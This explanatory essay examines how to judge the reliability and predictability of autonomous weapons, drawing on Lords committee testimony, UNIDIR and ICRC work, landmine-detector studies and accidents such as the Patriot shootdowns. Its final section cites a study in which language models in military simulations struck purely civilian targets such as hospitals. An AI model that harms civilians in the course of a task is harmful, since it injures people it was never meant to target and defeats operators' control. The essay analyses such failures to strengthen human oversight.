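# Unreliable and unpredictable autonomous weapons: how to judge reliability, recognise malfunction and keep operators in control

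## What reliability and predictability mean for an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The operator decides when to activate it, roughly where it will operate and what kind of target it should look for. Sensors and software determine the rest, so the operator does not know which object it will strike, or exactly when and where.

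Autonomous weapons are older than the current wave of artificial intelligence, and most existing ones run on simple fixed rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, lists the usual examples in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019): air defence systems with an automatic mode against incoming rockets and missiles, similar systems that protect tanks, and some loitering weapons, which circle over an area until they detect a radar and then dive on it. A 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found 49 systems that met the ICRC's definition. Almost all of them attacked objects rather than people, under human supervision, in places with few civilians, such as the open sea. Much of their dependability came from those restrictions, and the ICRC already noted a trend towards swarms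 and mobile weapons that search an area for targets.

### One engagement, from sensor to shot

Muffy Calder, a professor at the University of Glasgow, told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee in May 2023 that these weapons are cyber-physical systems (*Artificial intelligence in weapons systems*, hearing transcript, 2023). Sensors collect data from the physical world, software uses the data to determine what is happening and what to do, and actuators (motors, release mechanisms, firing circuits) carry it out. Communications connect the parts to each other and to the outside.

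An operator might send a drone to search a stretch of road for armoured vehicles. The operator sets the area, the flight time and a target profile, which is a general description of what counts as a target. The drone's sensors can degrade, fail or, in Calder's phrase, "downright lie". Even a sensor upgrade can cause problems if the software was designed for the old sensor's images.

In the next step, recognition, the software turns the readings into a label, such as "armoured vehicle", usually with a score attached. If it learned to do this from example images, its developers may be unable to explain why it gave a particular label. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) warns that giving such opaque software authority over attacks could cause mistaken engagements that are unforeseen and perhaps unforeseeable.

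The software then checks the label against its rules, testing whether the object is inside the permitted area and whether the score is high enough. People call this step the decision, though according to the same paper a machine cannot decide or choose in the sense that a person does. If the checks pass, the actuators fire. This last step is the one that matters to Calder, who is bothered by AI that controls weapons firing but not by AI in an air-conditioning system.

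The communications link between a weapon and its operator may lag or drop out at any stage, and some weapons have autonomy for that case. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe "last mile targeting", in which software takes over the end of an attack when the connection to the operator fails. A weapon can therefore be remotely piloted for twenty minutes, for example, and autonomous for the last ten seconds.

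Because the steps form a chain, small error rates add up. If each of five steps succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds 0.99⁵ of the time, or about 95%, so about one engagement in twenty fails at some step. Real failures are rarely so independent, since a dirty lens, for example, also impairs recognition. This is one reason *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of work at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), recommends assessing these weapons as "systems of systems" instead of looking only at the AI inside.

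### A disputed definition

The definition at the top follows the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator, and it expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, but *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) still used the 2023 wording as its standard example that November.

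The House of Lords committee proposed two definitions in its final report of December 2023, but the Government declined to adopt either. A "fully" autonomous weapon is one that, after activation, can identify targets, choose among them and attack them with lethal force while the operator does nothing more. A "partially" autonomous weapon has some degree of autonomy in critical functions such as identification, classification, interception and engagement. The first definition is close to the American wording, while the second covers far more weapons, including those that will not fire until a person approves.

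Other definitions are much stricter. In 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and declared in the same document that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry chose a strict definition so that it could make this declaration. The ministry has since softened the definition. The philosophers Taddeo and Blanchard, writing in 2022, required an artificial agent able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood object that nobody could properly test a weapon that alters itself in the field, so this requirement makes autonomous weapons unlawful by definition. The objection seems a little harsh, since changing an internal state need not mean learning, and Taddeo and Blanchard treat the ability to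 change the system's own rules as optional.

Diplomats took more than a decade to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) wrote in March 2026 that international forums used no agreed definition. By November, Lundgren and Wood reported that the UN's expert group had settled on one, close to the American text but limited to lethal weapons. They find it too broad because debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people. In Washington, Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing terms, while CSIS would extend the definition to cover the software that picks a drone's targets as well as the drone itself.

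The broad American definition is more useful for judging dependability because the same questions apply to crude and sophisticated weapons, and the crude ones offer useful lessons.

### Reliable, predictable, or only one of the two

Reliability is the probability that a system does what it is required to do, for a stated time or number of uses, under stated conditions. The figure is almost meaningless without the conditions, because a weapon that is 99 per cent reliable on a dry test range may not be as reliable in a wet city. The conditions of use are the places, times, weather, targets and opposition for which the makers designed and tested the weapon.

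Predictability is how well people can say in advance what a system will do in a given situation and what effects it will have. Spazian and colleagues point out that it varies with the surroundings and with how well the users understand the machine, so it is neither fixed nor universally measurable. For example, the engineer who built a weapon may foresee behaviour that surprises a crew new to it.

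At the 2023 hearing, Lord Grocott asked whether any of this was new. He said every weapon raises the question of whether it works, and wondered whether a machine gun works better at some temperatures than others. He had a point about reliability, which the ICRC treats as a concern for every complex system. But it regards predictability as the special problem of autonomous systems.

A machine gun can illustrate the difference between reliability and predictability. If it works 99 times in 100 in cool weather but always fails in the heat, and one mission in ten falls on a hot day, it will succeed in about 89 missions out of 100. That is poor reliability, but the failures in the heat are predictable, so a commander who knows about the fault can avoid using the gun on hot days and expect it to work 99 per cent of the time on the rest. A second weapon that succeeds 95 times in 100 in any weather,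 and fails for reasons nobody can find, is more reliable overall, but no rule about when to use it will improve its success rate.

The opposite case, a weapon that is reliable but unpredictable, is more dangerous. The ICRC's example is the anti-personnel landmine. A good mine always detonates under a certain weight. It is predictable in what the ICRC calls the narrow sense, because the process by which it works is known. It is unpredictable in the broad sense, which concerns the outcome, because nobody can say who will step on it or when. States banned such mines in 1997 after they had killed and maimed civilians in most places where armies laid them. The anti-radar loitering weapon is also reliable but unpredictable. It may home in on the right type of radar every time, but the user does not know which radar it will attack, where, or whether civilians live nearby.

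Some specialists think predictability gets too much attention. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) argues that designers can make these weapons highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviours. It also questions what "predictability" requires and doubts that focusing on it will prevent awful outcomes. The complaint about vagueness is fair, but a narrow range of behaviour protects bystanders only if someone also limits where the weapon can encounter them. Landmines, for example, are highly reliable within a very narrow range of behaviour, yet they still harm people who step on them.

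### Three kinds of unpredictability

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a UNIDIR study of predictability in military AI, starts from this vagueness. UNIDIR conceded in its press release for the study, *Mystery Machines* (2020), that what "predictable" means for an intelligent system remained significantly ambiguous. Holland Michel therefore separated three senses of the word.

One kind of unpredictability concerns the system itself, which may not perform in use as it did in testing. The loitering weapon's detector may have picked out the right radar in every trial and then confuse it with a similar one in service. Another kind concerns the operating environment. Even a detector that never errs will send the weapon wherever a radar is transmitting, and the user cannot list those places beforehand, which is usually why the user wanted an autonomous weapon. The last kind concerns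 effects. The weapon may strike the right radar at the expected site, but the blast may still reach a clinic that nobody had marked on the map.

Each of the three calls for a different remedy. More testing reduces doubt about the detector but does not help with the clinic. The ICRC recommends limits on area and flight time because they narrow the range of things the weapon can encounter, but they will not fix a bad detector. A reviewer told that a weapon "is predictable" should therefore ask in which sense.

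### Broken, or working as built

A weapon malfunctions when one of its parts, physical or digital, stops working as designed. For example, a steering fin may jam, an infrared sensor may fail, or a program may crash. Technicians can usually find the faulty part and replace it.

A weapon can also attack the wrong thing when every part is working. Suppose the drone over the road learned to recognise armoured vehicles from pictures taken in open country, then meets a tracked excavator half hidden by trees. The software gives the excavator a high score, the rules permit an attack, and the missile hits it. This is a wrong engagement, an attack on something that is not a lawful, intended target, yet technicians who examine the drone afterwards will find no faulty part. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decision-making, uses the term "predictability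 problem" for the difficulty of anticipating what an AI system will do even when it functions as designed.

US policy has long treated malfunction as one cause of failure among several. The first version of Directive 3000.09, as the Federation of American Scientists reported in 2012, listed it alongside human error, failures in the interaction between people and machines, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attack. Most of these affect ordinary weapons too, but autonomous weapons differ, according to Holland Michel in a UNIDIR statement on a later study, because their ways of failing are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Inevitable" looks about right for a weapon that relies on machine learning to recognise targets in a crowded place, though it is a strong word for one with a single simple task in an empty stretch of sea.

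Calder told the Lords that with rare events it is very difficult to tell an error from something really unusual that has just happened. For example, an odd reading may come from a faulty sensor or an unusual object.

A legal rule for weapons that "can" select and engage targets does not, read strictly, cover an autonomous weapon that has malfunctioned and temporarily cannot do so. Lundgren and Wood would add "if properly functioning" to the definition, so that a broken autonomous weapon still legally counts as an autonomous weapon.

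### In the loop and on the loop

A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must approve each attack, and a human on the loop if it attacks by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. Usage varies. Calder described the human in the loop as able to start or stop actions, and the human on the loop as overseeing the whole system but not individual events. Under the American definition, a weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous.

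On-the-loop supervision works only if the operator knows what is going on, has time to step in, and has some means of doing so, such as a radio link or a physical switch. The ICRC treats all three as necessary but doubts that they are enough, because operators come to trust the machine too much. Operators often run out of time, and air defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before their supervisors could switch them off. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a Dutch researcher who testified alongside Calder, suggested moving the human's decision to the planning stage, when there is more time. He called this prior control.

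The line between the two positions is shifting in practice. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine describes a future move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true, because the quoted passage comes from a chapter about the future.

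Anyone reviewing such a weapon for approval has to work in a particular order. The reviewer first finds out where the weapon's behaviour becomes unpredictable, because that determines what to test. The reviewer should then set the acceptable error rate before seeing any results, so that nobody is tempted to adjust it to fit them. After testing, the reviewer calculates how much the results can prove and compares them with field trials and combat, where weapons often do worse. Some faults will still get through, so the crew needs a way to notice a malfunction in time, and someone has to settle which decisions stay with the operator. The reviewer has a sound basis for approving, restricting or withdrawing the weapon only after these steps. The Lords committee put many of the same questions to the British government in 2023.

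## Tracing the sources of unpredictability

A reviewer can start with the three sources of unpredictable behaviour that the Oxford philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo described to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee in April 2023: the technology, the surroundings in which people use it, and opponents who manipulate it. Alexander Blanchard, her frequent co-author, added that autonomous systems can also behave unpredictably when they react to one another.

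### Learning from examples

An engineer who writes a rule for recognising armoured vehicles can reread it later. With machine learning, developers instead collect thousands of example pictures, label each one, and run an algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its labels match theirs. The finished model contains whatever pattern happened to separate the pictures in that collection, which may not be the pattern the developers had in mind.

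UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) mentions an old story about a program that learned to find tanks in photographs. The pictures with tanks and those without were taken on days with different weather, so the program had learned to tell cloud from sunshine. The story may be apocryphal, but programs can learn incidental differences like this, and testing on more pictures from the same days would not expose the mistake.

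Dutch researcher Jurriaan van Diggelen told the Lords committee that a model can predict only from patterns in its training data. Van Diggelen recommended a varied training set and outside testers who look for cases the developers missed. Both measures help, but only with cases that someone has thought of in advance.

Opacity makes the gaps hard to find. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* distinguishes models that are opaque in practice, because they have too many connections for anyone to check, from models that are opaque in principle, because nobody can say what their inner layers mean. Large learned models are usually both. A user who does not know what triggers an error cannot write a rule for avoiding it.

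Mathematical proof can partly overcome this problem. In 2016 UNIDIR wrote that nobody could formally prove how a machine learning system would behave. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes an underwater inspection vehicle whose engineers have since applied verification to the neural networks that label its sonar images. But a proof needs a precise statement of what to prove, and nobody has a mathematical definition of what an armoured vehicle looks like.

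### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to train or test a learned system and the data it receives in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several forms of shift using p(x) and p(y|x), where x is a picture and y is its correct label. p(x) describes how often each kind of picture appears, and p(y|x) describes how likely each label is to be correct for a given picture.

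In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relationship between inputs and labels, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, the correct label for a snow-covered tank is still "tank", but the model's training data contains few images like it. Changes in brightness and contrast also cause covariate shift, as does moving a system to another country. The paper's example is a car designed for American roads but driven on British ones.

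In a label shift, the mix of objects changes although each kind of object looks the same as before. This can make a detector's alarms much less reliable even if its error rates stay the same. For example, a detector might flag 95% of armoured vehicles and wrongly flag 2% of other vehicles. In a test set where half the vehicles are armoured, about 98% of its alarms would be correct. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is armoured, 10,000 vehicles would include 100 armoured ones, of which it would flag 95. It would also flag 198 of the 9,900 others, so only about 32% of its alarms would be correct.

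In a concept shift, the pictures look the same but the right answer changes. For example, a militia drives white pickup trucks through a town one month, and an aid agency drives the same model there the next. More training pictures will not help, because the information that distinguishes the two is not in the picture. UNIDIR gives a related example in which a weapon has permission to attack any unidentified moving vehicle in an area, and a bus full of civilians then drives in.

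Armed forces seldom publish figures for how much accuracy their systems lose in this way, so the best public evidence comes from related research. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 detector configurations on photographs like those a drone or ground robot might take, showing replica landmines lying on the ground. The pictures used to develop the detectors came from Italy, and the harder test set came from the United States, with different slopes, camera angles, distances and backgrounds. The study scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, locates them roughly correctly and raises fewer false alarms.

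The best detector on the familiar data, YOLOv12-Small, scored 0.908. No detector scored above 0.799 on the American pictures, so YOLOv12-Small must have dropped by at least 0.109. RF-DETR-Large scored highest on those pictures, so a buyer who relied on the familiar data would have chosen the wrong detector for use abroad. Even RF-DETR-Large missed about a third of the mines.

Lekhak and colleagues also describe a steeper fall in accuracy in earlier work by Baur and colleagues. That detector was 99.3% accurate on test images that the researchers had only partly withheld from training, but 71.5% accurate on images they had withheld completely. Partial burial and overhanging plants reduced its accuracy further.

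Labelling errors can cause some of the apparent drop in performance. In the original version of the landmine collection, the labels for the American pictures had the two mine types swapped. After Lekhak and colleagues corrected this, one family of detectors scored about 25 points higher on those pictures. A reviewer who sees a terrible result from a new location should check the labels before attributing it to the model.

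These experiments concern mine clearance, not attack, and the figures do not apply to any particular weapon. If anything, the test was easy, because the mine types stayed the same and nobody was trying to fool the detector. Larger models have not removed the problem. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) cites recent benchmarks in which even foundation models (large, general-purpose models) built for this kind of imagery performed inconsistently under different shifts.

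### Chance, worn sensors and changing software

Lord Browne of Ladyton, a member of the Lords committee, worried about sending machines to war when, even in a laboratory, "they are not guaranteed to behave the same way twice". Some systems include deliberate randomness. Many trained recognisers do not, and return the same score for exactly the same image, but a moving camera almost never supplies the same image twice. If the rules permit an attack at a score of 0.90 or above, a vehicle that scores 0.91 in one frame may score 0.89 in the next because a shadow moved, even though the two scenes look identical to an observer.

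Muffy Calder told the same hearing that this also complicates testing. One run is enough to test a fixed program on a given input, but a probabilistic component needs repeated runs, which give a rate instead of a yes or no. Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of artificial intelligence at Southampton, added that such a system may misread its situation, or read it correctly and still take an unexpected action.

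Ageing sensors can also cause distribution shift. If developers trained a recogniser on images from clean lenses, every scratch moves the incoming data a little further from the training set, even when the surroundings stay the same. Working sensors can mislead too. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missile launches because its satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, recounts that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a first strike of only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. He relied on knowledge of strategy that the warning system did not contain.

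Software integration, or joining separately built parts, adds faults that no part has by itself. In 1979 American missile-warning computers falsely reported a major Soviet nuclear attack, and the United States began preparing to retaliate. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, the causes included training data being inserted at the same moment as a brief circuit failure in a ground station. Neither fault alone would have looked like an attack. Backup parts can make this problem worse. UNIDIR warns that each one adds connections, and so more chances for unplanned interactions between components.

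Repairs carry a similar risk. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, Wallach (2016) argued that correcting any error or adding any feature can change a system's behaviour in ways that only another round of extensive testing will reveal. He thought no military could afford to repeat such testing for systems under continual upgrade. The pace of upgrades has since increased. Developers may retrain a model within weeks, so a new version can replace the old one before reviewers have finished assessing it.

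Learning in the field is harder still to review. A weapon that adjusts its own model during a mission is no longer the weapon that was tested, and two weapons from the same factory may come to behave differently. Van Diggelen's advice to the Lords was "no online learning". Developers should choose and check all the training data themselves. This is sensible and fairly easy to follow, since a developer can freeze the model before delivery. However, the weapon then cannot adapt when conditions change, so the user has to notice the change.

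### Weather, distance and the enemy

The same weapon, with its software unchanged, can be predictable on one mission and unpredictable on the next. Weather and terrain are the most obvious reasons. Fog hides edges, low sun casts long shadows, and snow covers the markings that recognition software uses. These conditions also change together, although testers probably tried each one separately. A winter storm may dim the picture, shake the aircraft and weaken the radio link within the same minute.

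A remotely controlled system needs an instruction for what to do when its radio link fails. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues include a case study of drones that inspect underground mines, where there is no satellite navigation and signals drop out. The engineers' fallback was for the drone to retrace its path and land. An inspection drone loses only time by turning back, but an armed drone may have to fly a predictable route over enemy guns, and if it carries on, it will attack without supervision. Commanders may also cut the link on purpose. UNIDIR notes that radio silence can preserve surprise, but operators then cannot see or stop what the weapon is doing.

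The longer a mission lasts, the more the situation at the moment of attack can differ from what the operator knew at launch. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 30 kilometres in half an hour, so a weapon that searches for that long may find vehicles that were far outside the area when the operator approved the mission. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues list range, duration, payload and capacity to adapt among the features that make such a weapon more hazardous.

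Running a system for a long time can also expose faults in its software. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, an American Patriot missile defence battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* describes a timing error that made the Patriot's tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they had not hurried to install it because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

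Opponents will try to act in ways an autonomous weapon was not trained to handle, as van Diggelen pointed out to the Lords. This makes past success a weaker guide to future success. Testers who try a weapon on a hundred foggy mornings learn something about how it will perform on the next one, because fog does not respond to the results. But an opponent who learns which situations the weapon handles well will avoid creating them.

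The crew wants the weapon to be predictable, but commanders do not want the enemy to predict it. A design that makes the weapon's limits clear to the crew but keeps them secret from everyone else helps only until the enemy has watched the weapon for a while.

### Machines reacting to machines

The kind of interaction between systems that Blanchard described to the Lords committee has already happened in finance. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. American regulators found that an automated program had completed a very large sale in 20 minutes, when it would normally have taken several hours. High-speed trading programs reacted to the sale and to one another, and prices collapsed. Scharre uses the episode as a warning about weapons, but notes that other researchers dispute the official account and that prosecutors later charged a London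 trader with manipulating the market. The analyses still agree that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

Each program may have followed its rules correctly, but the crash came from a loop in which one program's output became another's input, faster than people could follow. Opposing military drones could form a similar loop. A patrol drone might turn towards an unknown drone to identify it. The other drone might treat the turn as a threat and switch on its targeting radar, which the first drone's rules would classify as hostile.

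Nobody can test such a loop fully in advance. Ten systems can interact in 45 pairs and a hundred systems in 4,950, not counting larger groups. The loop also includes the enemy's software, which testers will not have access to. After the 2010 flash crash, stock exchanges introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast, and these tripped more than a thousand times on one day in August 2015. No central body can pause both sides' weapons in a war, so each side would have to build its own circuit breakers and hope that the other had done the same.

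The comparison is limited because trading programs act thousands of times a second on prices they help to set, while drones must first fly into position. It fits best where weapons already react in seconds, as missile defences do, or where many weapons share a small area.

### Five good stages and one bad day

The sources above affect different parts of the weapon, so a reviewer has to combine their effects. In a chain of five independent stages from sensor to shot, lowering each stage's success rate from 99% to 98% lowers the whole chain's success rate from about 95% to about 90% (0.98⁵), which roughly doubles its failures.

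The stages often do not fail independently, because one condition, such as dust, can blur the camera, cause recognition errors and spoil the aim. Suppose each stage works 85% of the time in dust and 99.4% of the time in clear air, and one mission in ten takes place in dust. Averaged over all missions, each stage still works 98% of the time, as before. The whole chain works about 92% of the time, slightly better than the first estimate, but in dust it works only about 44% of the time (0.85⁵). A reviewer who sees only the average could approve a weapon that fails on most missions in dust.

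Safety checks protect less when they can fail for the same reason. If two independent checks each miss one bad target in 50, both will miss the same target only once in 2,500. But if both rely on the same blurred image, they may miss together almost as often as either does alone, so the second check adds little protection.

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several things fail at once from the same cause. Scharre's example is the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, which could withstand an earthquake, a power cut or a flood on its own. In 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's outside power and set off a tsunami. Waves of more than 40 feet crossed 30-foot walls and disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators. Autonomous weapons can also fail together because thousands of copies may carry the same software. Every copy then shares any fault in that software, and the same conditions can trigger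 it across a whole front on the same day.

### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will always produce such combinations. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators foresee. In a tightly coupled system, there is no slack between the parts, so trouble in one spreads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called the serious accidents that result "normal" because, though rare, they are unavoidable.

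Perrow's main case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown it. A pressure valve then opened as it should but failed to close, and its indicator was broken. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and twenty minutes. Each fault was small and preventable, but together they left trained operators facing some 2,000 alarms and guessing at what was wrong.

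Scharre applied the theory to weapons, using the Patriot as evidence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews kept their Patriot systems on standby because a battery had already shot down a British aircraft by mistake. On 2 April, one battery displayed an incoming missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the system to "ready" to prepare for an attack, but it was in automatic mode, so the switch caused it to fire. Its missile hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Army investigators never worked out why the missile homed in on that jet.

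Rare faults become likely when there are enough opportunities for them. Sixty Patriot batteries were in Iraq while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and a Pentagon panel estimated that there were millions of possible encounters between the two. If a fatal error happens once in a million encounters, the chance of at least one in three million encounters is 95%.

Scharre worries more about how long it takes to stop an autonomous system's failure than about how often failures start. The damage depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the system runs before somebody corrects it. People halted the Patriots after each mistake, but a weapon that nobody can reach might keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and its copies might do the same.

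The weakness of Perrow's theory is that "inevitable over a long enough time" applies to almost anything with a failure rate above zero. It doesn't give reviewers a failure rate, so they can't use it to distinguish a system that fails once a week from one that fails once a century. More usefully, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that anyone who applies the theory to a particular AI system should first explain which interactions are supposed to cause failures. For a weapon, that means identifying the parts that interact, the causes of failure they share and the time available to intervene.

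### Organisations that rarely fail

Another group of researchers, including Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, asked why the same sort of technology so rarely goes wrong. They studied aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and power grids whose staff had avoided major accidents for long periods, and called them high-reliability organisations. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises these organisations' habits. Staff study every near miss and treat a long run without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They distrust simple explanations, keep a few people watching the whole operation, and practise improvising. Anyone may raise an alarm and stop work.

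This partly answers a dilemma Perrow posed. Tight coupling calls for central control, because there is no time to argue, while complexity calls for decisions by people on the spot, because only they can see what is happening. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) explains that the successful organisations do both by centralising goals and culture and leaving decisions to the front line.

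In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis air defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone on board. According to Scharre's later book, which Dietterich cites, the US Navy afterwards adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis ships. Dietterich concludes that nobody should use AI where the surrounding organisation cannot reach this standard. An office that checks alerts from face recognition cameras might reach it, but a police officer with a face-recognition body camera, facing somebody who may be armed, has no time to check whether an alert is false.

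UNIDIR doubts that the model carries over to autonomous weapons. The habits Dietterich lists are those of people who can see the system and interrupt it, which is much harder when a weapon operates far from its crew. UNIDIR adds that safety always competes with other aims, and that a military must also consider secrecy, urgency and an enemy. These are strong objections to relying on the crew during an attack, but they are weaker before and after it, when staff can still study near misses, restrict missions and withdraw a faulty version.

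*Machine Failing* argues that both schools start too late, because they concentrate on the people who operate a system, after developers and contractors have made most of the important choices. It cites a study of military aviation accidents that attributes 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage. The Patriot failure at Dhahran fits this account better than Perrow's, since the cause was well understood and a correction existed. Better discipline in the battery would not have helped much either, because the problem was poor communication between the developers and the soldiers who used their software. Some supposedly unpredictable failures had therefore been predicted, but the crew was never told.

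### Is unpredictability intrinsic to AI?

The chair of the Lords committee, Lord Lisvane, asked Taddeo whether the need for caution came from ignorance and would fade as people understood these systems better. Taddeo replied that experts are cautious because they know the limits well, and that these limits are "intrinsic to the technology itself".

Taddeo calls this the predictability problem. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) includes unexpected correct results in the problem as well as mistakes, such as when an anti-radar weapon finds a genuine enemy radar where nobody expected one.

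One argument for Taddeo's position is mathematical. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, including Taddeo, point out that formal proofs of the limits of prediction date back to the 1950s. They cite a 1956 paper by Henry Rice, whose theorem shows that no general method can decide, for every possible computer program, whether its behaviour has a given property. The theorem does not settle the dispute, because it applies to ordinary software as much as to AI and does not prevent an engineer from proving something about one particular program.

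The better argument is that these models learn from examples, and many different models can fit the same 10,000 pictures equally well but disagree about the next one. The examples do not determine which model is right, and the developers are using examples because they could not write down the rule. More data reduces the disagreement but does not end it, particularly for pictures unlike any in the collection.

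In an interview in The Cipher Brief's *A Revolution in Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre observed that complex systems can surprise people even when they run on rules and use no deep learning, the technique behind modern image recognition. The Patriot missile systems of 2003 are an example. Taddeo's claim that unpredictability is "intrinsic to AI" is therefore wrong if it means that only AI is unpredictable. The claim is more defensible if it means that further study cannot remove the unpredictability of a learned system.

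Van Diggelen accepts much of this and proposes that people find well-defined contexts, test the system in those, and use it only there. If its behaviour is still very unpredictable to the people in charge, van Diggelen told the committee, "we should not use it". Calder agreed. Verity Coyle of Amnesty International, who wants a treaty restricting these weapons, agreed in part. Coyle would ban systems whose targets, area or running time are too broad for anyone to foresee the results, but would allow some missile defences under narrow limits and frequent testing. One example was Phalanx, a gun that protects warships, which crews can switch on and off and which does not learn.

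Taddeo's claim that the machine's limits are permanent and van Diggelen's claim that people can keep the machine away from them can both be right if the context stays as narrow as it was in testing. A ship's defence system can rely on an incoming missile's speed and heading because the attacker cannot easily give these up. A van in a city street has no such features. Conditions at sea are not always simple either, and the crew of the Vincennes mistook an airliner for an attacker there.

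*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* relies more on people, arguing that experienced soldiers with good judgement can use a machine responsibly without fully understanding it, provided they know enough about what it does. That seems right for deciding whether to launch, but their judgement helps much less after launch if the communications link is down. Soldiers also develop judgement about a machine by using it, and frequently retraining the machine makes that experience obsolete.

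Lord Grocott asked whether any of this differs in principle from a machine gun that may jam. It does not, since every weapon fails in some conditions and landmines can be unpredictable without any AI, but the practical difference is large. A gunner can tell that the day is hot, but a crew cannot see that a shadow has raised a vehicle's score above the recogniser's threshold. A jammed gun also stops firing, whereas a recognition error may send a working missile to a new target.

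*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. For weapons, this would often mean preferring a cruder system with known limits to a more accurate one with unpredictable errors. The rule cannot be absolute, because no useful weapon is perfectly predictable. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues treat predictability as a matter of degree, and note that a machine's physical limits restrict what it can do even when it behaves unexpectedly. A drone with fuel for ten kilometres, for example, cannot attack a target fifty kilometres away. They would tolerate a very unpredictable component if its errors did negligible harm, so a reviewer has to decide how much harm is acceptable before deciding how much unpredictability to allow.

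## Deciding how much error is acceptable

A reviewer needs a requirement that specifies what counts as a failure, how many times it may happen in a given number of opportunities, and the conditions of use. No test could show that a weapon falls short of "reliable enough", because the phrase does not define failure. For the drone that searches a road for armoured vehicles, the requirement might read: "In daylight and dry weather, on rural roads, with a trained crew, the drone attacks no more than one in 1,000 of the non-target vehicles it sees." The number is only an example, but testers can check a drone against a requirement like this at a stated level of confidence.

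### What counts as a failure

Scharre defines failure as any situation in which a system no longer behaves as its operator intends. This includes the drone that attacks an excavator while all its parts work, which a definition based on broken parts would miss. But the definition is too broad for a single limit on acceptable failures, because some failures do far more harm than others.

A missed target can lead to the deaths of soldiers who relied on the weapon, but it seldom harms bystanders, whereas a wrong engagement often does. An attack outside the permitted area or time is a failure even if it destroys a real enemy tank, because the commander checked for civilians only within those limits. A failure to stop on command may do no harm on a given occasion, but it leaves the operator unable to stop the other failures once they begin.

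Each type of failure also needs its own denominator. Testers can count missed targets per target present, wrong engagements per non-target seen, boundary violations per flight hour and failed stops per command. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* counts the average number of strikes per simulation on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals, and keeps a separate count for dual-use targets, such as railways and power plants. The separation is worth copying because a strike on a railway may be lawful. However, the average doesn't show how strikes on civilian targets were spread across simulations. Over 30 simulations, an average of 0.1 could mean three simulations with one strike each or a single simulation with three.

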